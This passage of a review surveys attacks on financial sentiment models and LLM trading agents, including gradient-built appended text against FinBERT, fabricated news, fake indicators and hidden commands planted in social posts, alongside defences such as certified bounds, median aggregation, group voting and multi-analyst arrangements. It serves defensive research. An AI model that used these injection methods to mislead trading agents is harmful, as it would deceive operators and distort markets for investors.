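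The attack lowered FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5% on Financial PhraseBank, a collection of news sentences labelled by people with financial knowledge. Both models had been fine-tuned on sentences from this collection. On two datasets that neither model was trained on, one of tweets and one of headlines, the attack changed about half of FinBERT's predictions and a little over 40% of FinGPT's.

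Three kinds of rewording caused most of the errors. The models often missed a comparison between two figures when the paraphrase dropped a word such as "rose" or "up". They also misread good news about bad things, such as a shrinking loss. FinBERT's answer changed from positive to negative when the paraphrase said that a loss "fell" instead of "narrowed". Finally, a single word could outweigh its context, as when a forecast that sales would "fall between" two figures was classified as negative.

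The cost to a trader depends on how an attack changes the prediction. As tommijohnsen points out, a change from positive to neutral cancels a trade, while a change from positive to negative can reverse it. FinGPT's predictions mostly changed to neutral, while FinBERT's switched to the opposite label more often. Two models with similar attack success rates could therefore lose a trader very different amounts of money.

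Leippold and Turetken propose training on the paraphrases, combining models with different designs, or rewriting every sentence into a standard form before classifying it. tommijohnsen reports no test of these defences and doubts the last one, because financial language has no agreed standard form.

### Adversarial training against added text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, tested an adversarially trained FinBERT. Their attack, ChameleonAttack, appends text to a sentence instead of replacing words in it, and works in two stages.

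Like the search that Xie and colleagues used, the first stage follows the target model's gradients through in-between values, which here are mixtures such as 60% of one word and 40% of another. It gradually forces each mixture towards a single word. The resulting text is effective but reads like gibberish, so a second language model makes it fluent.

The translation stage barely lowers the attack's success rate and makes the text read much more naturally. On Financial PhraseBank, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time without translation and 92.5% with it, while a language model's naturalness rating rose from 1.3 to 4.5 out of 5. Replacing the gradient search with a random one cut the success rate to 12.3%, so an outsider without a copy of the model would probably do much worse. The study's headline figure of 93.4% is for FinBERT on positive tweets, the highest result for any model and category.

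The researchers compared ChameleonAttack with GCG, which also searches for strings of tokens but doesn't make them fluent, and with TextFooler, which swaps important words for synonyms. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against FinBERT with each defence.

| Defence | ChameleonAttack | GCG | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 75.4% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 88.0% | 60.5% | 5.2% |
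| Trained detector | 85.0% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial training | 75.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |

Adversarial training was the most effective defence against all three attacks. It prevented 71% of TextFooler's successes and 47% of GCG's, but only 19% of ChameleonAttack's. ChameleonAttack still fooled the trained model three times in four. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that stopping it would require training on examples of similar attacks. They don't report the trained model's accuracy on unmanipulated text, which the training may have reduced.

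It is also unclear how many of ChameleonAttack's successes are errors. Unlike a synonym swap, an added clause can bring in new information that might change a careful reader's mind too. The researchers compared the original and attacked sentences using another language model's embeddings and got a similarity of 0.85 out of 1. A score like that shows that two sentences share a subject and much of their wording, but not that they have the same implications for the share price.

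### When one word reverses the news

The main difficulty with adversarial training is that texts with similar wording can have different meanings. It rewards a model for giving the same answer when a few words change, but in a financial report a single word often determines whether the news is good or bad.

Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested the effect of replacing a key term with its opposite instead of a synonym. From 657 financial sentences, a language model selected 317 that named a company or other specific subject and gave a performance figure. It then changed the key term in each, for example from "profit" to "loss" or from "revenue" to "cost", and left the names and numbers alone. An accurate sentiment model should usually have changed its label.

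FinBERT kept the same label in 288 of the 317 cases, or 90.85%. It still rated a sentence positive when an oil company's rising operating profit became a rising operating cost. It rated a sentence negative when another company's earnings "dropped" 16%, and again when the losses dropped instead. It correctly changed its answer when a growing profit became a growing loss. In Cioboata and Bildea's figures, FinBERT kept its label for 94% of negative sentences and 90% of positive ones, which contradicts their statement that positive sentences were the most affected.

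The true error rate may be somewhat lower than 90.85%. The study counts every unchanged label as a failure, which assumes that each replacement reversed the sentiment, and it doesn't check this against labels from human readers. A sentence may contain other news that justifies the old label. Four of the sentences were neutral to begin with, and neutral has no obvious opposite. Even so, the examples are plain mistakes, and a few doubtful cases can't explain such a high rate.

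This result is compatible with Leippold and Turetken's, in which FinBERT's answer changed when a paraphrase kept the meaning. Here the answer stayed the same even though the meaning changed. Both results would be expected from a model that relies on words like "fell" and "dropped" regardless of what fell, which makes it too sensitive to the verb and not sensitive enough to the noun.

Adversarial training can fix the first problem while making the second worse. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "profit" and "loss", tend to have embeddings that are close together. Suppose these two are 0.08 apart and training shifts each embedding by up to 0.1. The allowed shifts around "profit" then include the embedding of "loss", so training pushes the model to give a sentence the same label whichever of the two words it contains. Synonym lists compiled from embeddings can cause the same problem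 if they include opposites.

FinBERT was trained in the ordinary way, so its failures don't show that adversarial training causes this problem. They do show that there is little room to make models less sensitive. They also show that an attack success rate for synonym swaps is not enough on its own. A model that rated every sentence positive would have a perfect score of 0% on that test but would keep its label on 100% of the reversed sentences, so a designer should report both figures.

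Cioboata and Bildea suggest, but have not tested, training on pairs of sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings, so that the model learns to distinguish them. Combined with paraphrases that keep the original label, such pairs would teach a model which small changes in wording should affect its prediction.

This would be harder for a model like StockNet, which learns from price movements instead of sentiment labels. If a tweet reported rising profits and the stock went up, the training data contains that rise, but nobody knows what the price would have done if the tweet had reported rising losses. A designer would have to guess the label for the altered tweet or train a separate sentiment model.

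### Proof by interval bounds

Testing can't establish whether a model withstands every allowed combination of word swaps, because there are too many to try. If each word in a 16-word tweet has four allowed synonyms, the tweet has 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, versions. Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that covers every version.

Interval bound propagation does this by tracking the lowest and highest value that each number in the model could take. Suppose a simple model adds up one contribution per word and predicts a rise if the total is above zero. Whatever synonyms an attacker picks, the first word contributes at least 0.3, the second at least 0.0 and the third at least −0.2. The total can't fall below

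0.3 + 0.0 − 0.2 = 0.1

The score therefore stays positive, and the program has proved the prediction of a rise after three lookups, without trying a single combination.

A neural network has many layers, so the program repeats the calculation for each one. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, its lowest possible value is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1 and its highest is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4. These bounds become the input to the next layer. If the lower bound of the final output is above the threshold, the prediction is certified.

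The method never certifies a prediction that an allowed swap could change, but it often fails to certify a safe one because it treats each quantity as varying independently. For example, a − a is always zero, but if a lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These overestimates build up through the layers, and for a normally trained network the final range is usually too wide to prove anything. Designers therefore train the network to keep the bounds narrow, using the worst loss within the bounds as the inner maximum of adversarial training.

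Jia and colleagues trained models whose predictions could be proved stable under word substitution. Their best model classified about 75% of IMDB reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8% for a normally trained model, and the share proved to stay correct was almost as high. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The models were small networks of an already dated kind, because the bounds used in the proofs are much looser for large language models.

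Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds, so it can't exceed clean accuracy. This limit is serious for stock prediction, because a loss of eight points, as on the film reviews, would remove all of StockNet's advantage over guessing. The loss might be different on tweets. Many stock predictions also lie so close to the threshold that even a random swap changes them, and no method can certify those.

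### Proof by random masking

Randomised smoothing avoids loose bounds because it treats the model as a black box. A program makes many random variations of a text, runs the model on each, and takes the majority answer. The method then proves stability by counting how many of the variations an attacker's change could affect.

In one version, the program hides most of the words. For example, it might show the model only four words of a 16-word tweet at a time. There are 1,820 ways to choose the four, and each word appears in a quarter of them. If 80% of these partial tweets lead to a prediction of "up", an attacker who replaces one word can affect at most 25% of the 1,820. At least 55% will still lead to "up", so the majority prediction can't change.

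In general, if a text has n words, the program shows k of them and the attacker replaces m, the share of partial texts that could change is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With two replaced words the share rises to 45%, which could bring the vote for "up" down to 35%, so the proof fails. For longer texts there are too many selections to try, and the program has to estimate the vote from a random sample. The guarantee then holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

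Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used masking to certify more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, against any change to five words. They did the same for SST-2, a set of short film reviews, against changes to two words. Another version of smoothing swaps in random synonyms instead of hiding words. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used it to certify BERT, the general language model on which FinBERT is based.

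AG News is an easy case for masking, because a few words are often enough to tell sport from business. But whether a company's news is good can depend on one noun and one verb, and only 5% of the possible selections of four words out of 16 include both.

The masking proof allows the attacker to replace a word with any other, including its opposite. If a model's reading of "operating profit rose" is certified against any one-word change, the model must also give the same answer for "operating loss rose", which would be a fault in a model that reads financial news. Proofs based on synonym lists avoid this problem as long as the lists contain only true synonyms, so someone who knows finance has to check them.

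### How far anyone has got with a financial model

The closest thing to a certificate for a financial text model is theoretical work on FinBERT. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) try to explain why paraphrases like Leippold and Turetken's succeed. They consider a target model and a separate "proxy" model, which is used to judge whether a paraphrase is close enough to the original. In their FinBERT example, the proxy is Sentence-BERT, a general model for comparing sentences.

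The attacker may change the text until the proxy's representation has moved by a distance η. How far the target's representation can move meanwhile depends on how much the target stretches the directions that the proxy regards as small. They call the largest such stretch, squared, the attackability index λ\*. If γ is the distance from the original sentence to the target's decision boundary, no flip is possible when

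η · √λ\* ≤ γ

Suppose the distance to the boundary is 0.3 and η is 0.1. With an index of 4, the target's representation can move by at most 0.2, so the prediction is safe. With an index of 16, it can move by as much as 0.4, and the proof fails. The prediction might still be safe, because the largest movement may not be towards the boundary.

An operator could use the same theory to estimate what share of sentences are vulnerable. For a fixed model, if the operator calculates the condition exactly for 1,000 representative sentences, the measured share will be within about 4.3 percentage points of the true share, at 95% confidence.

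All of this holds for a simplified model in which text varies smoothly and the network responds linearly. Real text changes one word at a time, and real networks are nonlinear. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to add a margin for the network's curvature, but an operator would need a reliable upper limit on that curvature and a way to relate the smooth changes to actual paraphrases. The method can find fragile sentences, but it doesn't certify FinBERT's predictions on real headlines.

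The proxy could also bring back the problem of reversed meanings. If it rates "profit rose" and "loss rose" as close, a model that correctly separates them will look vulnerable to attack. Nobody appears to have published certified accuracies for a financial sentiment or stock-prediction model under actual changes to words.

### Extra posts and false reports

Even a perfect certificate against synonym swaps would not cover the added-post attack that Xie and colleagues used on StockNet. The proofs above start from a fixed set of words and limit how far each can change, whereas an added post introduces new words.

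In the three-word example, the total stayed at or above 0.1 under every allowed synonym. If a new post contributes −0.3, the total can fall to −0.2 and flip the prediction, even though the original words are unchanged. In StockNet, a new tweet also reduces the weight given to the genuine ones. A guarantee against added posts must limit the influence of a whole post, whatever it contains. Adversarial training can include added posts among its attacks, but it then covers only posts like those used in training.

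Stability under rewording doesn't help against a fabricated claim. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested is misleading in every wording, so a certificate would only show that the model responds to it consistently. A more capable model doesn't reliably solve this either. When Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest false reports on five stocks, the reports changed the decisions of GPT-5, a reasoning model, in 45% of trials, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4o.

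## Combining many posts so that a few cannot decide the prediction

Robust aggregation combines many posts or model outputs so that a few bad ones have bounded influence. Unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on identifying the bad posts. It can therefore limit the damage from an added post that is well written, relevant and false, as long as the feed contains enough honest posts about the same company.

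### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Suppose a sentiment model scores each post from −1 (bad news) to +1 (good news), and ten honest posts about a company score 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. An attacker then adds posts that score −1.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. Another is to take the median, which is the middle score when they are in order, or the average of the middle two if the number of scores is even. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest scores and averages the rest. The trimmed mean in the table drops 20% of the scores at each end, rounded down to a whole number of posts.

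| Added posts | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 6 | −0.15 | −0.09 | 0.25 |
| 9 | −0.28 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

The mean turns negative after four added posts, the trimmed mean after six, and the median after ten. The median fails abruptly, dropping from 0.20 to −0.40 when the tenth post is added.

Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push the result as far as an attacker likes. The mean's breakdown point is practically zero in a large feed, because a single value can move the mean any distance if it is extreme enough. The trimmed mean has a breakdown point equal to the share it drops at each end, here 20%, and the median has a breakdown point of 50%.

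The breakdown point overstates how fragile the mean is for sentiment scores, because no post can score below −1. Added posts at −1 turn the mean negative only when their number exceeds the sum of the honest scores. That sum is 3.6 in this example, so it would take four posts. If the ten honest posts averaged only 0.05, one added post would be enough.

The median's 50% breakdown point can also overstate how well it protects a prediction. As long as bad posts are a minority, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores, but those scores may have different signs. If six honest posts score 0.3 and four score −0.3, adding three negative posts makes the median negative. Investors often disagree about a stock, so an attacker may need far fewer posts than the breakdown point suggests.

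### When one early post is right

The median can also discard real news. Suppose nine posts praise last week's results and score 0.3, while the newest correctly reports that the chief executive has resigned and scores −1. The median is still 0.3, while the mean falls to 0.17. A model that uses the median won't react until about half the posts mention the resignation, and by then the share price has probably fallen. The median, like a text-only filter, gives a true report the same treatment as a false one with the same wording.

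An operator could shorten the time window so that old posts drop out sooner, but this leaves fewer honest posts, and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. If only three honest posts arrive in that hour, three false ones can control the median. A longer window, such as the seven-day average in the system that Rizvani and colleagues attacked, dilutes a false headline but also delays the response to a true one. The median is therefore better suited to measuring the general mood about a company than to trading on breaking news.

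### A trading system built on tweet averages

Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, built and published a trading system that summarises tweets with ordinary averages and counts. FinBERT scores each tweet from the 24 hours before the market opens. The system then condenses the tweets into 13 features, including the average positive score, the share of negative tweets, the number of tweets and the average number of likes. A recurrent network uses these features and past price changes to forecast a range of possible returns for the day. If the forecast is above a threshold, the system buys at the open and sells at the close.

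The average number of likes is easier to manipulate than the share of negative tweets. Each tweet counts only once toward the share, but a single tweet with thousands of bought likes could greatly change the average.

The number of honest tweets matters just as much. Over five years, Deza and colleagues collected 1.2 million tweets about the toy company Hasbro and 16,500 about Diamondback Energy, or roughly 660 and 9 a day. If the honest scores average zero, an attacker needs about 73 tweets scored −1 to lower a day's average by 0.1 for Hasbro, but only one for Diamondback. Hasbro's total may be inflated because its ticker, HAS, is also an ordinary word.

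Deza and colleagues changed the 13 features directly instead of writing false tweets. They used the model's gradients to find the most influential ones and kept each feature within its historical range, so a check for unusual values would miss the changes. The owner of a model can use the same method as a stress test.

For Charter Communications, the researchers altered the features to raise the average of the forecast range. A rule that bought on any predicted rise then traded on 74.7% of days instead of 40%, and its average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. A stricter rule, which required an unusually large predicted rise, traded on 26.3% of days instead of 7.4%, and its average return fell from 0.73% to 0.27%. The 0.73% is a rough figure because it comes from fewer than ten trades.

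Changing the forecast didn't always lose money. With Autodesk shares, the stricter rule earned 2.2% with the forecast unchanged. It lost 6.6% when the researchers shifted the forecast's average in one direction and 4.9% when they shifted it in the other, but one change to the forecast's spread raised the gain to 10.3%. A worse forecast can cancel a trade that would have lost money, and a small change may not cross the threshold. Deza and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, including its trading rule, instead of measuring only forecast errors.

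They also found that the forecast's average (the centre of the predicted returns) took less manipulation to shift than the forecast's other parameters, such as its spread. They recommend trading rules that depend less directly on this average, and systems whose performance declines gradually as conditions get worse. Because this average is not the mean score of the tweets, the study doesn't show whether replacing the tweet averages with medians would help.

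### A vote that a few accounts cannot reverse

Averages and medians work on scores, but many models take the text itself as input. An operator can limit each account's influence on such a model by assigning every account to one of, say, 25 groups. The model makes a separate prediction from each group's posts, and the operator uses the majority prediction.

All of an account's posts go to the same group, so an account can change at most one vote, even if it posts a hundred times. Suppose 17 groups predict a rise and 8 predict a fall. An attacker who reverses four of the 17 leaves the vote at 13 to 12, so the result stands. Reversing a fifth would change it. With an odd number of groups, a vote of a to b can withstand

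(a − b) / 2

corrupted groups, rounded down. This guarantee covers any text the attacker might write, including false reports. The assignment must depend only on the account itself. Otherwise, adding new accounts could move honest ones between groups and change more votes than the formula allows.

The method comes from work on poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into separate parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they proved that the result for at least half of the test images would withstand over 500 added or removed training images. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs.

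An operator who regularly retrains a model on new tweets could use this method, as published, to stop a few planted tweets from biasing the next version. It would not protect the trained model from false posts in the live feed unless the operator also split the feed.

A guarantee is only useful if the groups often agree by a wide margin, and stock predictions are not accurate enough to make that likely. If each group's prediction were independent and right 55% of the time, about 15% of votes would split 17 to 8 or wider. About 73% would split 14 to 11 or wider, which is enough to withstand one bad account. Real groups would agree more often because they share the same prices and often the same news, but they would also make the same mistakes.

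Many stocks don't have enough posts for 25 groups. Even StockNet's daily limit of 40 tweets would give each group fewer than two, and its dataset averages only about 1.3 tweets per stock per trading day.

Overlapping groups give each model more data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version of this for training data. For example, a defender could split the data into nine parts and give each part to three of nine models. Each model then trains on about a third of the data instead of a ninth, but one bad example can affect three votes instead of one.

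Another option is to run the model on many random selections of posts and take a vote over its predictions. This resembles the word masking in the previous section and adapts randomised ablation, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi that hides most of an image's pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, randomised ablation guaranteed the prediction for the median test image against changes to 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for the previous method.

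In a feed of 40 posts with two false ones, about 24% of all possible selections of five posts contain a false post. If at least 62% of all selections predict a rise, then most selections drawn only from the 38 honest posts also predict a rise. Splitting posts into separate groups avoids the random sampling that masking often needs. Levine and Feizi argue that using separate groups for training data makes little difference to the share of cases that can be certified.

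### An attacker with hundreds of accounts

These guarantees hold only if the attacker controls few of the inputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks on training data, notes that majority-vote defences assume this. The assumption is weak on a social network, where accounts are easy to create. Dakuo Wang told IBM Research that a manipulator could create a few hundred fake Twitter accounts.

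An attacker's 100 accounts, if assigned to the 25 groups at random, will miss fewer than one group on average. Keeping the assignment secret doesn't help much. Assuming that one account can control its group's prediction, an attacker who knows the groups needs five accounts to reverse the vote of 17 to 8, and one who doesn't needs about nine.

A per-account cap limits how much each account can contribute, for example to one average score a day. In the earlier example, ten posts from one account would count as one, so the median would stay at 0.3 instead of turning negative. The attacker would need ten accounts, so the cap makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. It also gives a news agency that posts 50 different stories a day no more influence than someone who posts once, unless the operator makes an exception.

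Reputation weights give established accounts more influence than new ones. If each of the ten honest posts comes from an established account with a weight of 1, and new accounts have a weight of 0.1, the attacker can still turn the weighted median negative with 100 new accounts. Limiting the combined weight of all new accounts, such as to 20% of the total, is safer. With that limit, no number of new accounts could turn the median negative in this example.

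Weighting posts by an account's age or reputation also limits the influence of a genuine eyewitness with a new account. An attacker can get around the weighting by copying accurate news for months to build a reputation, buying an old account or hacking a trusted one. If a news agency's account counts as much as ten ordinary accounts, a hacker who posts one false story from it can turn the weighted median negative. Bot detection can remove some fake accounts before the posts are combined, but it does not remove a hacked account.

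### One false report among 240 headlines

A language model that reads the whole feed at once doesn't average the posts, and nothing in its design limits the influence of a single post. Adding honest posts may therefore not dilute a false one.

Wang and Saxena added one fabricated item and 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines to the feed of their GPT-4o-mini agent for Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia. They ran each of the twelve combinations of stock and headline count five times. In every run, the fabricated item changed the agent's decision from the one it made on the same feed without that item. If the 240 headlines had each scored 0 and the fabricated one −1, the mean of all 241 scores would have been only −0.004.

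Adding 240 headlines is a less demanding test than it sounds. The headlines were synthetic, covered the general economy instead of the three companies, and came from a pool of only twelve, so the largest feed repeated each one 20 times. None of them contradicted the false claim. Even a careful human reader would pay more attention to serious news about Apple than to 240 general headlines. The result shows that irrelevant text doesn't dilute a false report, but not that the agent would believe the report if other posts denied it. Wang and Saxena describe genuine contradictory reporting about the same company as the stronger test and leave it for future work.

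An agent that reads everything together can also mistake one author's claim of agreement for several opinions. In Wang and Saxena's main test, texts claiming that several sources had reached the same conclusion changed 61.6% of decisions. A group vote would count such a text as coming from one account, however many sources it mentions.

### Separate answers from a language model

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, applied group voting to language models that answer questions using passages from a search. Their method, RobustRAG, splits the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. By contrast, when several model analysts read the same feed, one false post can reach all of them.

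Free-text answers are hard to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing but don't match. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps only those that appear in enough answers, then asks the model to answer from these keywords without the original passages. If the threshold is three answers, one malicious passage can't introduce a keyword by itself. It can still add the third count to a keyword that appears in two honest answers, so the proof covers every combination of keywords that the attacker could add in this way.

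Another version, meant for longer answers, works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when given each group of passages. Each probability is at most 1, so a manipulated group has limited influence on the total. If the top two tokens have similar totals, the program can use the token that the model would choose without any passages.

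On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the ordinary method. Xiang and colleagues proved that 38% of answers would stay correct even if the attacker knew everything about the defence. In tests with actual attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. They used older models, including GPT-3.5, and concentrated on cases with only one malicious passage in ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a newer method that combines overlapping groups of three texts. Its default test is also easy for the defender, with one poisoned text among eight.

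Xiang and colleagues tested general questions and biographies, and Levine and Feizi tested images, so their figures don't show how well group voting would work on market text. A trading agent is an easier case in one respect, because its answers are simple to count when it can only buy, sell or hold. The extra cost is small, since Wang and Saxena put the price of one GPT-4o-mini decision at about $0.0005, and 25 decisions would cost little more than a cent. The operator can run them at the same time.

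The difficult part is deciding how to count groups that contain no relevant news. RobustRAG lets the model answer "I don't know" for a group and leaves that group out of the count. In a feed like Wang and Saxena's, where one false report is the only news about the company, only the group containing that report would be counted, so the report would decide the prediction. Counting the other groups as votes to hold would outvote the false report, but it would also outvote an equally isolated true one.

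Xiang and colleagues state that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, or even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. This condition often isn't met in the first minutes of breaking news, when only one post mentions the event. A vote across posts becomes more useful once the company and several reporters have responded, because their posts can outvote the false report, but by then a fast trading agent may already have placed its order.

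## Checking a claim against other analysts, other sources and its origin

Suppose the only post about a company this morning says that police arrested its chief executive overnight. An operator has no other posts to combine it with, but can still check the claim before trading on it.

A consistency check compares the claim with data the agent already holds, such as prices. In a review by model analysts, several language models assess the same post, and the agent trades on their joint assessment. Corroboration means finding another source that learned of the reported event independently. A provenance check establishes who issued the report and when.

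Agreement among analysts, corroboration by other sources and proof of origin are easy to confuse. If three model analysts read the same post and agree that the arrest it reports is serious, their agreement does not corroborate the arrest. A company's signature on a statement shows who issued it, but the statement can still be false.

### Comparing a claim with data the agent already has

Wang and Saxena, in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, replayed five of their strongest texts on three OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs of each combination. Two reported false hard facts. The other three were a vague claim about mood, a panel of fake technical indicators and a claim that several sources agreed. The table shows how often each model changed its decision.

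| Model | False facts | Vague mood | Fake indicators | Fake agreement | All five texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o never acted on the fake indicators. The agent's prompt contains the real ones, so a capable model can detect the contradiction. Wang and Saxena explain GPT-4o's resistance to fake agreement the same way, but that explanation is less convincing because their published example mentions a coming partnership, which no price indicator can contradict. GPT-4o may instead have given little weight to hearsay.

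A consistency check can only catch a false claim if the agent has data on its subject. Nothing in the prompt contradicts a report of an arrest, for example, and GPT-4o changed its decision in 93% of trials with false facts.

GPT-5, a reasoning model, handled false facts better than GPT-4o but did worse on fake indicators and fake agreement. The false facts never changed its decision on Apple or Microsoft, where it had no position. They changed its decision in an average of 72% of trials on Tesla, Nvidia and Amazon, which Wang and Saxena describe as stocks it already held. The prompt describes selling as a way to close a position, so GPT-5 may have kept its decisions on Apple and Microsoft because it had no shares to sell, rather than because it doubted the reports.

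These comparisons rest on little data, since each figure for mood, indicators and agreement comes from a single text and 15 trials. GPT-5's randomness setting is also fixed, so Wang and Saxena used the majority of three unattacked runs as its baseline, and some of its 45% may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, the results give an operator no reason to expect a larger model or a reasoning model to reject a false report.

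Liu and colleagues tested a check for consistency with price history on the Bitcoin agent that their AutoRedTrader program attacked with altered news. Before each decision, the agent received a summary of recent prices, including returns, volatility and the largest recent fall. The summary also described what followed similar periods in the past.

The share of decisions that the attack changed fell from 26.67% to 18.33%, or from 16 decisions to 11 over the 60-day test. The share of planted items in the news the agent retrieved also fell, from 69% to 42%, so the agent may have resisted better partly because it read less false news. Returns don't help settle the question. The agent earned 23.5% without an attack, 22.3% under attack, and 32.3% under attack with the price summary, while a cruder attack raised its return to 52.7%.

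A more basic problem is that true news often contradicts recent prices. If a stock has risen steadily for a month, its chart won't reflect an arrest made last night. An agent that discounts reports that contradict the trend will also discount genuine surprises, which are the most valuable news to trade on. Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't measure this drawback.

### News about the wrong company

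Language models already check, without being told to, whether a report concerns the company they are trading. Wang and Saxena inserted false reports that named Apple, Tesla or Amazon, unchanged, into the feeds for six companies. The GPT-4o-mini agent changed its decision in 7% of trials on average.

All of these changes were in decisions about Nvidia or Alphabet. Most involved Nvidia, where an average of 32% of decisions changed, and reports about Amazon changed 29% of decisions about Alphabet. Amazon buys Nvidia's chips and competes with Alphabet in cloud computing, so serious news about Amazon could affect either company, and these reactions are not obviously mistakes.

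This check protects against stray news, but an attacker can get past it by naming the right company, and may not need to name one at all. The two most successful texts in the study referred only to "this company" or its finance chief, and they changed the agent's decision in every trial on all 15 stocks. Adding the ticker made no difference. The agent usually ignored a report that named another company, but treated a report without a name as being about the stock it was trading. Discarding items that name no company is an easy fix, but an attacker can easily get around it by adding a name.

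### Three ways to arrange model analysts

Many trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Wang and Saxena tested whether this makes a system harder to mislead, using three arrangements that all end with the same trader prompt as their single-model agent:

- **Chain:** a news analyst reads the feed and passes its assessment to a risk evaluator, which passes its own to the trader.
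- **Separate analysts with an aggregator:** three analysts examine the same feed, one for the company's fundamentals (its business and finances), one for technical indicators and one for sentiment. An aggregator combines their reports into one assessment for the trader.
- **Debate:** three analysts form independent views, exchange them over two rounds, and give the trader the full record.

The test used eight stocks and one text for each of the five types of fabricated information, with five runs of each combination, or 200 attacked runs per arrangement. An attack counted as successful if it changed the decision to buy, sell or hold.

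| Attack | Single model | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Fake agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |
| Average, rescored | – | 31% | 9.5% | 83.5% |

The first set of averages compares every arrangement's decisions with those the single model made without an attack. This could overrate a system that seldom trades, because it would often match the single model's decision to hold. Wang and Saxena therefore rescored the same runs against each arrangement's own unattacked decisions. The aggregator's result barely changed, but debate scored worse than the single model.

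Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to what the trader reads. The aggregator compares the alarming report with the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators, then writes a cautious summary, and the trader usually doesn't act on it. In a debate, the analysts repeat the false report to one another until the trader sees three analysts who appear to agree.

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run of every arrangement, including the runs in which the trader ignored it.

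### What the 9% leaves open

The aggregator's result is the best Wang and Saxena measured for any defence, but the test made it easy for a cautious system to score well. Without an attack, the single model traded only one of the eight stocks and held on the other seven. A system that always held would have scored 12.5% on the original measure and 0% on the rescored one. The aggregator made the same eight decisions as the single model without an attack, which Wang and Saxena take as evidence that it isn't much more passive, but this evidence is weak because only one of those decisions was a trade.

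The test also included no true breaking news. If police had arrested the chief executive overnight, the technical analyst would still find nothing unusual in yesterday's prices, and the aggregator might write the same cautious summary. An arrangement that changed its decision after 9% of both false and true reports would be ignoring most news, whether or not it was true.

No one designed an attack for the aggregator either. The only tailored attack was for debate, where Wang and Saxena added a claim that analysts had unanimously decided to sell. On a different set of six stocks, this raised the success rate from 97% to 100% in debate and from 83% to 100% against the single model. Someone who knew about the aggregator could try writing a post aimed at every analyst, for example by including an event, an indicator and a change of mood. One-sided evidence, which can combine such items, was already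 the most successful type of attack against the aggregator.

The extra analysts also take time. The aggregator arrangement needs five model calls, and the last two have to wait for the ones before them. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena report that TradingAgents, a popular academic system with several analysts, takes over 240 seconds to reach a decision. That delay may not matter to an investor who trades once a day, but it is long for one who trades on breaking news.

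### Analysts who read different sources

The analysts in Wang and Saxena's test all read the same feed, so a single post could reach them all. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one analyst read market data, another read social media posts and a third read news. They ran the system on Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026.

The attacker either replaced a tenth of the news articles with false stories or added hidden commands to a tenth of the social media posts. The aim was to make the system buy, or to make it sell. The success rate is the share of days on which the attack produced the desired action, leaving out days when the system would have taken that action anyway. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

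| How the system decides | False news, aim to sell | Commands, aim to sell | False news, aim to buy | Commands, aim to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 1.6% | 44.2% | 51.2% |
| Analysts revise after reading one another, then average | 1.7% | 4.1% | 14.2% | 28.1% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 10.5% | 41.6% | 44.8% |
| One agent combines the reports | 5.6% | 21.0% | 23.6% | 33.2% |

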